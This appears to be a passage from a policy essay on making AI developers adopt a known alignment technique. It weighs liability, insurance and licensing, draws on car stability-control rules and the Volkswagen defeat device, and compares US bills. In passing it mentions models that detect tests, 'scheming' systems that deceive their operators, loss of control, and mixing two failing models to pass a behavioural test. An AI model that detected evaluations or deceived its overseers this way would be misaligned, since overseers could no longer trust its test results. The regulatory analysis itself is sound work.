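A developer that left out T might well lose a negligence case. Weil expects courts to ask whether the developer used well-established alignment techniques, and T would be one. The developer might lose even if its rivals had left T out too. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Tugboats commonly lacked one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a radio was cheap compared with the lost cargo.

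Strict liability would go further, since it doesn't depend on anyone identifying the missing precaution. Under a Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design, a developer would have to pay when its model does something that would be a tort if a human did it, provided neither the user nor a company that had modified the model intended or could have foreseen it.

Even for ordinary harms, fear of negligence claims can discourage a company from investigating the dangers of its own model, because the records may later help a plaintiff. This weakens the argument that liability makes use of the developer's knowledge. Strict liability, or a legal duty to investigate and document risks, would reduce the problem.

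The larger problem is irreversible harm. Money cannot fully compensate someone who has died. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* analyzes cases in which victims can affect their own exposure to a risk, and finds that negligence alone is inefficient when money cannot fully compensate them and that combining it with regulation may be best. Tort law also develops through cases, which can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment. A court can learn from the first faulty product and protect buyers of the next one, but this doesn't work for a disaster that can happen only once.

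In the worst case, the catastrophe destroys the developer or the courts, or kills most of the people who might have sued. Then *q* is zero in Shavell's formula, and liability gives the developer no reason to spend anything on preventing the harm, however large *h* is.

Courts could try to get around this by awarding extra damages in smaller cases. Suppose about a hundred lesser incidents occur for every $1 trillion catastrophe with the same cause. Adding $10 billion to the damages for each lesser incident would make the developer pay for the catastrophe in advance. But to choose that amount, a court would need to know how often small incidents turn into large ones and how bad the large ones would be, so it would face the same disagreement about risk that liability was supposed to avoid.

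A fine for leaving out T doesn't have these problems, because the authority can impose it before anyone dies or the company becomes insolvent. But it lacks the main advantage of liability, since people have to agree on T before writing the rule. Experts already agree on T, so Weil's argument is much stronger for precautions nobody has discovered yet.

### What insurance can add

A legislature could require developers to insure themselves against damages they could not pay. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, explains how this might make them more careful. The insurer bases its premium on the risk, so the developer pays for a possible disaster a little at a time, and pays less if the insurer can see that it is taking precautions. The insurer can also monitor the developer, require certain practices or refuse coverage. The law has to make the insurance compulsory, because a developer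 has no reason to insure against a bill it would never have to pay.

Insurance can also make a company less careful, because the insurer pays for the damage. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent damage more than make up for this. Trout cites a study of drilling companies by the economist Judson Boomhower as evidence that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes. But an insurer can cover a leaking well more easily than a $1 trillion catastrophe.

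Trout estimates that a single company can buy at most about $20 billion of insurance. Existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure, so they would not pay for many of the worst AI disasters. The US nuclear industry has had a similar limit since 1957, when the Price-Anderson Act capped its liability for an accident at the maximum insurance available. Kierans and colleagues point out that the cap does not limit the harm an accident can cause.

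A lower premium would not be enough to make a developer use T. Suppose T cuts the chance of a $20 billion claim from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. The insurer's expected cost falls from $200 million to $20 million, so it can lower the premium by at most $180 million, but the developer would give up $2 billion by using T.

An insurer would have much more influence if it refused to cover the model. If the law forbids release without insurance and no insurer will cover a model without T, the developer cannot legally release it. This is a private form of licensing, because the insurer decides which models can be released. Trout favors a single specialized insurer for catastrophic AI risks, preferably a mutual, which its policyholders own. A mutual would give each developer a stake in the safety of the others, but the developers would also own the body meant to restrain them.

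### What a license changes

A license requirement also relies on penalties, so the deterrence condition applies to an unlicensed release just as it applies to leaving out T. Licensing mainly raises *p*, because a major release is public and the authority can check whether the model has a license. Detection is then almost certain, so a fine only slightly larger than the gain is enough to deter an unlicensed release.

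The gain may be larger, however, because a developer that ignores the license requirement also avoids waiting for the review. At $22 million a day, avoiding a six-month review would be worth about $4 billion, on top of the $2 billion from leaving out T. A slow review therefore makes evasion more tempting. But the authority can act quickly against a violation it can see. If it halts sales after ten days, the developer has gained about $220 million, and a fine of a few hundred million dollars is enough to make the attempt unprofitable.

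A developer could also falsely state in its license application that it had used T. This would hide the violation again, but the false statement would be in writing, and the authority would know exactly which claim to check. How much licensing helps depends on whether the authority can check that claim. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a regulator that can test an AI service only from the outside, and treats any rule about the model's internal properties as unenforceable because the regulator cannot see them. If T leaves no trace in a model's behavior, a rule requiring T would have the same problem, with or without a license.

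Tests of behavior can also fail. Singh and colleagues prove that a license scheme can admit every provider that follows the rules, and keep out every provider that breaks them, only if a random mixture of two failing services always fails. Suppose a model must refuse at least 80 percent of dangerous requests in biology and 80 percent in hacking. One model refuses all biology requests but only 65 percent of hacking requests, and another does the reverse, so both fail. But a service that switches between them at random refuses 82.5 percent in each field and passes, although neither model is any safer.

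The advantage of an easily visible violation also depends on the developer releasing the model. If the developer uses the model only inside the company, outsiders may be no more likely to notice that it lacks a license than that it lacks T.

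## Requiring a technique without a license: the example of car safety

A government can make companies use a technique without making them apply for permission to sell. The United States requires every new car to have electronic stability control, a system that brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, but no official checks the system before the car goes on sale. The European Union requires both the system and approval before sale, so cars show how the two regimes handle the same known technique.

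### How a technique becomes compulsory

A legislature can require a technique by statute or tell an agency to write a rule. A licensing authority can make the technique a condition of approval, as nuclear regulators did with emergency cooling in reactors. A court can decide that any reasonable company would have used it, as in the case of the tugboat without a working radio. Only the license condition depends on prior approval.

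In 2005, Congress passed a statute requiring the Department of Transportation to write rules by April 2009 to reduce rollovers, "consistent with stability enhancing technologies". Congress left the details to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets US car safety standards. The agency issued its stability control rule in April 2007, two years early.

Most US car standards are performance standards. One limits how far a crash at up to 35 mph can compress a test dummy's chest, and the manufacturer decides how to stay under the limit. But some standards also name equipment, such as a brake pedal or a sun visor, as NHTSA (2020) points out in a notice about how manufacturers certify their cars.

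The stability control rule, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays* (2007), combines the two kinds of standard. Its design part requires a computer that monitors the driver's steering and how fast the car is rotating, and estimates how far the car is sliding sideways. The system must also be able to brake each of the four wheels separately and reduce engine power.

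The performance part is a driving test. The car coasts at 50 mph while a machine turns the steering wheel sharply one way and then the other, at larger and larger angles. One second after the steering wheel returns to straight ahead, the car must rotate at no more than 35 percent of its peak rate, and after 1.75 seconds at no more than 20 percent. Most cars without stability control spin out. Because a car that hardly responded to steering would pass, the agency also set a minimum distance the car must move sideways.

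NHTSA thought it almost impossible to devise a single test that only cars with stability control could pass. It also had no practical, repeatable test for understeer, in which a car keeps going straight instead of turning, and expected to need several more years of research to develop one. The agency rejected delaying the rule or leaving understeer out, on safety grounds. Instead, it specified the equipment in the rule and required manufacturers to provide, on request, a diagram of the system and an explanation of how its software handles understeer.

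A rule about technique T could likewise name T and give the authority a right to see the training records.

A drawback of requiring a specific technique is that the rule describes the version that exists when the agency writes it. NHTSA based its requirements on systems already in production, and left out a newer technology for preventing rollovers because the agency had too little data to judge it. The day before the rule was officially published, Joan Claybrook, president of the consumer group Public Citizen, objected that it required less advanced systems than manufacturers were already installing. In *New Rule for Electronic Stability Control Shortchanges Drivers, Consumers* (Claybrook, 2007), she warned that this made manufacturers less likely to keep selling the better ones. NHTSA thought manufacturers were very unlikely to weaken their systems' handling of understeer merely because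 the rule didn't include a test for it.

### Self-certification and type approval

Before a US manufacturer sells a car, the car must meet every applicable standard, and the manufacturer must use reasonable care in certifying that it does. The manufacturer can rely on simulations or engineering analysis instead of running the government's tests. NHTSA enforces the standards mainly by buying and testing new cars that manufacturers have already certified. If a car fails, the manufacturer has to recall it and repair it at its own expense, and may also have to pay a fine.

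In the official stability test, a machine turns the car's steering wheel, so a car without one cannot be tested this way. In 2016 NHTSA told Google, which had asked about a driverless design, that a manufacturer could not validly certify a car that the agency was unable to test. NHTSA withdrew that position in 2020, so a manufacturer may certify such a car if it acts in good faith and takes reasonable care. Self-certification can therefore apply a standard to a product that nobody can test in the official way, but the regulator then depends heavily on the manufacturer's evidence.

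Under European type approval, the manufacturer presents an example of a new model, or "type", to a national authority and may not sell the model until the authority approves it. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 661/2009* (2009) made stability control a requirement for approval of cars and vans. The US and European technical standards were similar. South Korea adopted the US standard and still complied with the international one that Europe used, according to the survey of national rules in Hynd, Wallbank and colleagues' *Costs and Benefits of Electronic Stability Control in Selected G20 Countries* (2019).

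| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Before sale | Manufacturer certifies its own cars | Authority approves each type |
| Rule adopted | April 2007 | July 2009 |
| First deadline | 55% of each manufacturer's output from September 2008 | New types from November 2011 |
| Later steps | 75% from September 2009, 95% from September 2010 | None |
| All new cars | September 2011 | November 2014 |

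The US dates allowed extra time for very small manufacturers and for companies that finish or alter vehicles built by others. Each manufacturer could choose which models to equip first, and one that got ahead of schedule earned credits to use later in the phase-in. The European timetable instead gave vehicle types already on sale three more years than new types.

### What difference the regime made

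Manufacturers had begun installing stability control long before either rule. In the United States, about 29 percent of light vehicles from model year 2006 had it, mostly sport utility vehicles and other light trucks. Among passenger cars, the share rose only from 20 percent in 2006 to 25 percent in 2008. When the phase-in began with the 2009 models, the share rose to 47 percent, then to 76 percent in 2010, 92 percent in 2011 and 100 percent in 2012, according to NHTSA's *Estimating Lives Saved by Electronic Stability Control, 2011–2015* (2017). The timing is good evidence that the rule changed what manufacturers built, even though it did not require a license.

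Some of that increase would have happened anyway. Before the rule, manufacturers told NHTSA they intended to equip 71 percent of their 2011 light vehicles with electronic stability control. But Congress had already ordered a rollover standard, so those plans may partly reflect the rule manufacturers expected.

Europe started from a higher level and finished later. Half of new cars had stability control in 2007, according to *ESC fitment rates rise ahead of 2011 deadline* (2009), an article from the British road safety group RoadSafe. In 2014, the year of the final deadline, the share was 84 percent, according to a figure published in the trade publication Just Auto from Bosch, which makes the systems. Lawmakers chose the 2014 deadline and could have chosen an earlier one without changing how approval works, so the later finish does not show that type approval slowed Europe down.

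Adoption also varied widely within Europe under the same approval system. In Sweden, more than 90 percent of new cars sold in 2006 had stability control, after a campaign involving the government, insurers and the car industry, according to the European Commission's *What is Electronic Stability Control (ESC)?*. From 2009, the safety-rating program Euro NCAP gave extra points to models that had stability control as standard or nearly so (*2010 Electronic Stability Control Tests*). These pressures had less effect on cheap cars. In five large European markets in 2009, manufacturers installed stability control in all of the largest cars but in only about a quarter of the smallest (Hynd et al.). A mandate mattered most for these small cars, and either regime could impose one.

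Cheating would probably have lost manufacturers money, which helps to explain why the choice of regime made so little difference. Stability control cost about $111 per car if the car already had antilock brakes. A manufacturer that left it out of a million such cars would save about $111 million, but an inspector could discover the omission by buying one car. The manufacturer would then have to recall all million cars, and adding the system to a finished car probably costs far more than building it in. A license adds little deterrence when the authority can easily check the product after it goes on sale. Buying access to an AI model, by contrast, might not reveal whether T was missing.

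### How many lives stability control saved

When NHTSA issued the rule, it estimated that stability control prevented 34 percent of single-vehicle crashes in passenger cars and 59 percent in sport utility vehicles, and that the system would save 5,300 to 9,600 lives a year once every light vehicle on the road had it. NHTSA credited the rule with only 1,547 to 2,534 of these, because manufacturers already planned to install the system in enough vehicles to save the rest. Even so, the rule's benefits easily justified its cost of about $985 million a year, or an average of $58 per new vehicle.

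The agency later estimated that stability control saved 1,949 lives in 2015 and about 7,000 from 2011 to 2015. Nobody can count deaths that didn't happen, so it worked backward from the deaths that did. If *F* people die in vehicles with the system, and the system prevents a share *E* of such deaths, then the number of lives saved is

*F* × *E* / (1 − *E*).

In 2015, 1,411 people died in single-vehicle crashes in passenger cars that had stability control as standard equipment. With *E* at 37.8 percent, the formula gives 857 lives saved. The other 1,091 or so lives saved were in light trucks and vans.

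The result depends heavily on *E*, which researchers usually estimate by comparing vehicles with and without the system. Webb (2025), in *Evaluation of Electronic Stability Control*, used 136 models that had changed from not offering the system to including it as standard. In police-reported crashes from 2013 to 2015, the system reduced the risk of a single-vehicle crash that began with a rollover by 47.7 percent, after adjusting for speed and vehicle type.

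Af Wåhlberg and Dorn of Cranfield University doubt that the effect is so large. In *The effects of Electronic Stability Control (ESC) on fatal crash rates* (2023), they looked at national US trends from 1991 to 2021. The relevant kinds of fatal crash were generally becoming less common before stability control arrived, and the decline was weaker afterward. They put the effect on rollovers at no more than two-thirds of earlier estimates and found no effect on single-vehicle crashes. The latter finding challenges NHTSA's count of lives saved, which covers only single-vehicle crashes.

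*Meta-analysis of the safety effect of electronic stability control* (af Wåhlberg and Dorn, 2024) found reductions of 38 to 75 percent for the main types of crash, but the results varied with the method. Af Wåhlberg and Dorn point to a problem with the way most studies measure risk. Researchers seldom know how far cars with and without the system have traveled, so they estimate how much each group was on the road from a kind of crash that stability control shouldn't affect, such as being hit from behind. This can mislead if safer drivers are more likely to buy cars with the system, or if drivers gradually take more risks because they have it.

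Webb's comparison reduces the problem of buyers' choices, because every buyer of a model's later version got stability control whether they wanted it or not. National trends are an imprecise measure of one device's effect, since many other things change the number of fatal crashes. Stability control probably prevents a substantial share of rollovers, but its total benefit is less certain than the official figures suggest. European estimates were even further apart. The European Commission's page cites about 500 deaths avoided a year if every vehicle had the system, while RoadSafe's *ESC* (2008) gives 4,000 if every car did. We cannot tell from any of these figures which regime saved more lives.

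### The Volkswagen diesel case

The United States does require approval for one aspect of a car, its exhaust emissions. Every car on sale must have a certificate of conformity from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which issues it after the manufacturer shows that the car meets the limits. A manufacturer therefore needs the government's approval for a car's exhaust but certifies the brakes itself.

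Starting with model year 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected when the car was in an official emissions test. The software turned the emission controls fully on for the test and made them less effective during normal driving. The cars passed in the laboratory, but on the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, pollutants that can aggravate asthma. The law prohibits such a "defeat device", and the EPA cannot certify a car that has one.

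Researchers at West Virginia University, working with the nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation, measured emissions on the road and found that they didn't match the certified levels. The EPA and California's air regulator investigated and demanded an explanation. Volkswagen admitted what it had done in September 2015, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The first notice of violation covered about 482,000 cars. In November, a second notice accused Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche of using a similar device in larger diesel engines, and company officials then admitted that all their US models with those engines had contained one since 2009. The total came to about 590,000 vehicles.

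In January 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. It agreed to pay another $1.5 billion to settle civil claims, including claims of customs fraud, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. It had already agreed to a separate multibillion-dollar settlement over the smaller engines. The EPA approved the first repairs that month and was still approving others in July 2018. Owners could legally keep driving their cars in the meantime.

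Prior approval failed here because the certificate depended on a test that the car could detect. AI models can sometimes detect tests too. Self-certification would have failed as well if the authority had later run the same test on cars it bought. The researchers succeeded because they measured the cars under different conditions. One week after the first notice, the EPA announced that it would add screening for defeat devices to its own checks. An inspector with full access to the software might also have found the code that detected the test, so an AI authority has reason to examine how a developer trained its model as well as how the model behaves.

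The threat of penalties did not deter Volkswagen either. The criminal and civil payments of January 2017 came to about $7,300 per vehicle. If Volkswagen had estimated a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, the expected cost would have been only about $730 per vehicle, not counting the other settlements. One set of road tests by outsiders did more to expose the cheating than years of official certification.

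The approval system was more useful once the regulators suspected a problem. They made clear they would not certify Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until the company explained the high emissions, so it risked losing the next year's diesel sales if it stayed silent. A developer that needed a license for each new model would be in a similar position if evidence emerged that it had left T out of the last one.

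### Where the comparison stops

Car crashes are common enough for regulators to learn from them. In 2005, 10,836 people died in US rollovers involving light vehicles. Some vehicles already had stability control and others did not, so NHTSA could compare their crash records before writing its rule. NHTSA credits its safety standards as a whole with preventing more than 860,000 deaths from 1968 through 2019. If T mainly makes a rare catastrophe less likely, an authority will have no comparable record of accidents to learn from. It would have to accept the experts' reasons for believing T works.

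Both car regimes were also slow. Stability control went on sale in 1995, but the United States did not require it in all new cars until 2011, and the European Union not until 2014. Neither rule applied to cars already on the road. By 2014, manufacturers had built about 118 million US vehicles with the system since model year 2006, less than half the number of registered passenger vehicles. Adding it to older cars would have cost too much. A Norwegian analysis that the European Commission cites put the benefits of gradual installation in new cars at four times the cost, but the benefits of adding it to every existing car at only 0.4 times the cost. A delay of several years leads to more road deaths, but no single car without stability control can kill thousands of people.

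A car manufacturer can usually correct its mistakes through a recall, but Volkswagen was still repairing its diesels almost three years after it admitted cheating. An AI developer that runs a model on its own servers could act much faster by withdrawing the model from every user at once. But if the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or a thief has copied them, no recall can retrieve every copy.

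## What US licensing proposals would require of a frontier developer

Checking a model before release avoids relying on a recall. Members of Congress have proposed such checks since 2023, but only some proposals would let an official block a model's release. The others would require the developer to submit to a test but let it decide whether to release the model.

### From the 2023 hearings to the first full schemes

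In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke the license of a company that broke its safety standards. That September, the subcommittee's Democratic chairman, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published a similar one-page framework. Under the framework, an independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To hold a license, a company would need programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting, and the body could audit it.

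Such a license depended on the company's procedures. The licensing body might have refused one to a company whose risk management left out a known technique, but the framework did not provide for a separate decision on each model.

*Frontier AI Regulation*, which came out between the hearing and the framework, distinguished a license to deploy a model from a license to develop one. An authority can examine the finished model before licensing deployment, but before licensing development it can examine only the developer's plans, security and past conduct, because training hasn't started. A development license could require the developer to include T in its training plan, and the authority could check that it had done so before granting a deployment license. Either license alone would leave a gap, because a developer can abandon its plan and a deployment license does not cover internal use.

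Two schemes from 2024 required permission at both stages. One was the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, a model bill by the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group. It sorted AI systems into tiers of concern, based largely on training compute, and a new agency would issue permits for the upper tiers. The other was the scheme in *Certified Safe*. In both, the developer had to satisfy the authority, which could refuse a model without T by finding the application inadequate.

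### The Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act

Five senators, led by the Utah Republican Mitt Romney, introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* on December 19, 2024. The bill expired when that session of Congress ended two weeks later. In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, published by Senator Hassan's office, one sponsor hoped the bill would be "a starting point for discussion". It is worth examining closely because it would have given an official explicit power to refuse a particular model.

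The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations that are either general-purpose or designed for work in biology, chemistry, nuclear technology or hacking. A new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department would design an evaluation. Any developer that wanted to release a covered model would have to run the evaluation, submit the results and give written notice.

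The under secretary in charge of the office could then open a review and would have 90 days to finish it. The office would grade the results against standard rubrics, demand more material if needed, and decide whether the developer had done enough to stop the model from producing dangerous outputs. If the risks to national security remained "insufficiently mitigated", the under secretary "may prohibit deployment". The developer would receive an explanation and could ask for another review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, each of which could take another 90 days.

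The bill gives the under secretary a veto, which falls short of a license in the strict sense. The under secretary doesn't have to review every model, and a developer doesn't need explicit approval to release one. The bill doesn't forbid release during a review, though the Secretary of Commerce could set timelines by regulation that might have that effect. Even the 1938 drug law made a company wait out a 60-day review period. The drug law also requires the FDA to refuse a drug when there is too little information to judge it, but the bill doesn't require the under secretary to do the same for models.

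The veto also covers only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. The office cannot require developers to use its evaluation to test for anything else. The evaluation compares the model with a person's ability to create one of these threats without it. The drafters evidently had in mind people who misuse a model, whereas T addresses a model that pursues aims its developer did not intend.

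Another clause, which comes closer to T, would require the office to issue standards for "red-teaming practices and other appropriate techniques" and require developers to implement them. (Red-teaming means attacking a model in a test to find its flaws.) The standards would apply during development and training, including data preparation, so a developer that skipped a required technique would be breaking the law well before release.

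These standards, too, may address only the five risks. An under secretary could still argue that T qualifies if a model without it might break into computer systems on its own, since that would be a cyber risk even if no one had asked for the attack. The argument is plausible, but a developer could answer that the bill defines its baseline by what people can do.

Even if the office won that argument, it could not automatically veto the model. The under secretary must check during a review that the developer has implemented the standards, but may prohibit the model only after finding that one of the five risks is still not sufficiently mitigated. A developer that skipped T but still did well on the evaluation would face a fine, and possibly a court order if the Attorney General sought one.

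The fine is at most $1 million a day, so it would take at least 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, to reach the $2 billion that leaving out T is worth. Anyone who knowingly deploys a prohibited model faces up to ten years in prison, which is a much stronger deterrent because a company cannot take on that penalty for an executive.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

The industry's support for licensing did not last. In May 2025, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". That September, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), which had a testing program in place of the license they had proposed earlier.

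The bill covers any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever its purpose. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if a joint resolution approving it became law. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models below that threshold, the bill would not cover those models until Congress changed the definition.

The Department of Energy would have 90 days from enactment to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. The program would offer classified testing, with red teams as skilled as sophisticated malicious actors, and would arrange outside assessments where feasible. It would also collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents". These include a threat to critical infrastructure, a risk that a foreign adversary will turn the system into a weapon, and "scheming behavior", in which a system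 deceives its designers or operators.

They also include loss of control, which the bill defines broadly enough to cover a system that pursues goals its designers did not intend. The department's testers would therefore be looking for the problem that T addresses, but the reviewers under Romney's bill would not.

A developer would have to participate in the program and give the Secretary any materials requested. These can include the system's code, the training data, the model weights, the "interface engine" and detailed information about training and architecture. (The drafters probably meant "inference engine", the software that runs a trained model.) An evaluator could tell from the training records whether the developer had used T.

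The duties may also begin before a model is released. Under the bill, anyone who takes steps to start training a covered system for commercial use is a developer, and participation does not depend on release. The department could therefore request records of a model that the company was still using only internally.

No person may deploy a covered system for use in commerce "unless that person is in compliance with subsection (a)". Subsection (a) contains only the two duties just described, and neither requires the system to pass the evaluation.

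The rest of the bill supports that reading. The program would give the developer a formal report on the risks and safety measures it had evaluated, and would develop "recommended" containment protocols and mitigation strategies. The bill does not require the developer to follow these recommendations, and it gives the Secretary no power to refuse a model.

The bill does not define "participate", so a determined Secretary might try to stretch its meaning. A developer that released its model halfway through testing arguably would not have participated, so the department might be able to delay a release until testing was finished. But a developer that completes the tests and does badly has still participated, and a Secretary who tried to keep its model off the market because of the results would probably lose in court.

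Violating the two duties or the deployment ban carries a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. For a developer that gains $22 million from each day of earlier release, the minimum fine would be less than 5 percent of that gain. A larger fine would get developers to take part, but not to use T. A developer could hand over everything required, learn from the department's report that its model needed T, release the model without T the next day, and owe no fine.

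The sponsors left the question of licensing to a later law. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommended standards, certification procedures and "licensing requirements", and would have to update it every year. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. This order makes sense if nobody yet knows what a license should require. If T already existed, the program would produce official evidence in its favor, and Congress would then have to pass a second law to require it.

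Hawley and Blumenthal renewed their push for the bill a year after introducing it. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported on September 15, 2026, that they were pressing congressional leaders for a vote. In their letter, they argued that recent incidents of "rogue AI agent swarms hacking into public websites" had removed any doubt about the danger, and that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." Their bill would put the government in charge of the evaluation, but the developer would still decide what to do about a bad result.

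Solender reported that Speaker Mike Johnson had signaled the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that lasted until after the November election.

### Warner's two bills

Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, proposed a lighter form of compulsory testing in July 2026 and a stronger bill in September. Under the July bill, a developer would give the National Security Agency (NSA) a model's weights and details of how it runs at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). A developer that did not comply would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available. That minimum is less than half a percent of the $22 million that a day of earlier release is worth.

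The law firm King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* contrasts this with the White House's voluntary scheme, under which companies may provide models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release. Warner's bill would make access compulsory, but it would not require the government's approval or compel a developer to fix problems found in testing. The NSA's director would only "share relevant guidance" to inform the company's voluntary actions. If the agency found that T was missing, it could only recommend T.

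The July bill also has a different trigger. It defines a frontier model as one that performs, or could be modified to perform, at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). This definition would cover a dangerous model that took little computing power to train. A compute threshold is easier to apply, because a developer knows before training whether a model will cross 10²⁶ operations but may have to test the finished model to learn what it can do.

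Warner's second bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, goes further. It would establish an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Frontier developers would have to put safety plans in place and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

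A board that can set technical standards could presumably require T in one, as the car regulator required stability control. It could then use the period of access to check before release whether the developer had complied. Roll Call mentions no power to refuse a model, though such a power would greatly affect a developer's decision about whether to use T. Applying T takes three months. If the board found on the first of the 45 days that T was missing, and could hold the model back until the developer added it, the release would slip by about six weeks. If the board could only impose a fine, the developer would compare the fine with its profit, as under any other penalty rule.

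On September 29, 2026, Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which fails if any senator objects (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. He said the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standards to address the "patchwork" of state laws.

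Cruz's first objection is about who should decide, and it would apply more strongly to licensing. The board in Warner's bill would write rules for the whole industry, while a licensing authority would also rule on each company's product.

President Trump and technology executives took a different approach on September 29, signing a joint commitment that stated "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", Roll Call reported. The document added that turning its steps into law might make sense "over time". Compulsory testing had Republican as well as Democratic support. Hawley argued in the Washington Post the same day that national security required mandatory testing before deployment.

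### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed the most drastic measure. Their bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). It would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits and pause advanced AI development, according to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026).

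The ban would make a superintelligent system illegal however carefully it was made, whether or not the developer trained it with T, so it gives nobody a reason to use T. It prevents harm by keeping such systems from being built. Developers would face a choice about using T only for models that remained legal, and the outcome would depend on what rules the new department could make.

### Compulsory testing compared with approval

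The table compares the proposals. "Burden of proof" means who must establish something about the model's safety before the authority can act or the developer can release the model.

| Proposal | Trigger | Stage | Who decides on release | Standard | Burden of proof | Sanction | Could the authority refuse a model for lacking T? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework (2023) | General-purpose or high-risk models | Licensing of the company | Independent body, through the company's license | Adequate safety programs | Company | Refusal of a license | Perhaps, by refusing the company a license |
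| Center for AI Policy bill (2024) | Tier of concern | Training and release | New agency | Adequate precautions | Developer | Refusal of a permit | Yes |
| *Certified Safe* (2024) | Frontier models | Training and release | Regulator | Success in planned experiments | Developer | No legal release | Yes |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (2024) | More than 10²⁶ operations, and the type of model | Release | Developer, unless the under secretary objects | Enough protection against five risks | Developer supplies results; under secretary must find a risk | Up to $1 million a day; up to 10 years in prison | Only if its absence left one of the five risks insufficiently mitigated |
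| AI Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938 (2025) | More than 10²⁶ operations | Release, though the duty to participate may start earlier | Developer | Participation and disclosure | Nobody | At least $1 million a day | No |
| Warner's July bill (2026) | Dangerous capabilities | 21 days before release | Developer | Access for the NSA | Nobody | At least $100,000 a day | No |
| Warner's September bill (2026) | Frontier models | 45 days before release | No power of refusal reported | Technical standards and security controls | Not reported | Not reported | A standard could probably require T; no power of refusal reported |
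| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (2026) | Superintelligence or its precursors | Development | Congress, through the ban | The system's capabilities | No proof of safety lifts the ban | Outright prohibition | No, the ban applies with or without T |

Only the two schemes that never reached Congress as bills would clearly allow a model to be refused for lacking T. Two other measures under discussion in 2026, the House's FRONTIER Act and a Senate draft based on a duty of care, belong with the powers to correct a particular model.

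If a model needs approval before release, an unfinished review keeps it off the market, so the developer has a strong interest in giving the authority what it needs. Compulsory testing can have the opposite effect. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a framework under which the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block it. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The institute concludes that the gate "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". A developer might benefit from supplying its records slowly if the deadline ran regardless.

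The veto in Romney's bill has some of the same weakness, because the office could not prohibit a model if it ran out of time or staff before making a finding. The bill authorized $50 million for the office and let it hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules. That could be enough to review a handful of frontier models each year, but probably not every modified version as well.

Neither S. 2938 nor Romney's bill would stop a developer from using a model internally, because both define deployment as providing access "outside the custody of the developer". In a letter of September 16, 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organizations asked the Senate for more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally" (ARI 2026). A license for internal use would have to define when that use begins, since a developer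 has to run a model to test it.

A short amendment to S. 2938 would turn compulsory testing into approval. The bill already forbids deployment by a developer that has not met the duties in subsection (a). If Congress added a duty to apply the safety measures identified in the program's report, a developer that left out one of them could not legally release its model. The department could use the materials that the bill already makes developers hand over to check compliance. But it would then have to decide which measures were good enough for each model, a decision the bill as written leaves to the developer.

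## What the penalty laws now in force can reach

While Congress debates compulsory testing, frontier developers already face penalties under laws in California and the European Union. New York's and Illinois's laws follow on January 1, 2027, unless a federal law displaces them. These laws can require a developer to publish a safety plan, to follow its own plan, or to reach a level of safety. A developer that doesn't want to use T can meet the first two requirements by publishing a plan without T and following it. The third is harder to avoid, but only the EU law includes it.

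### California's SB 53

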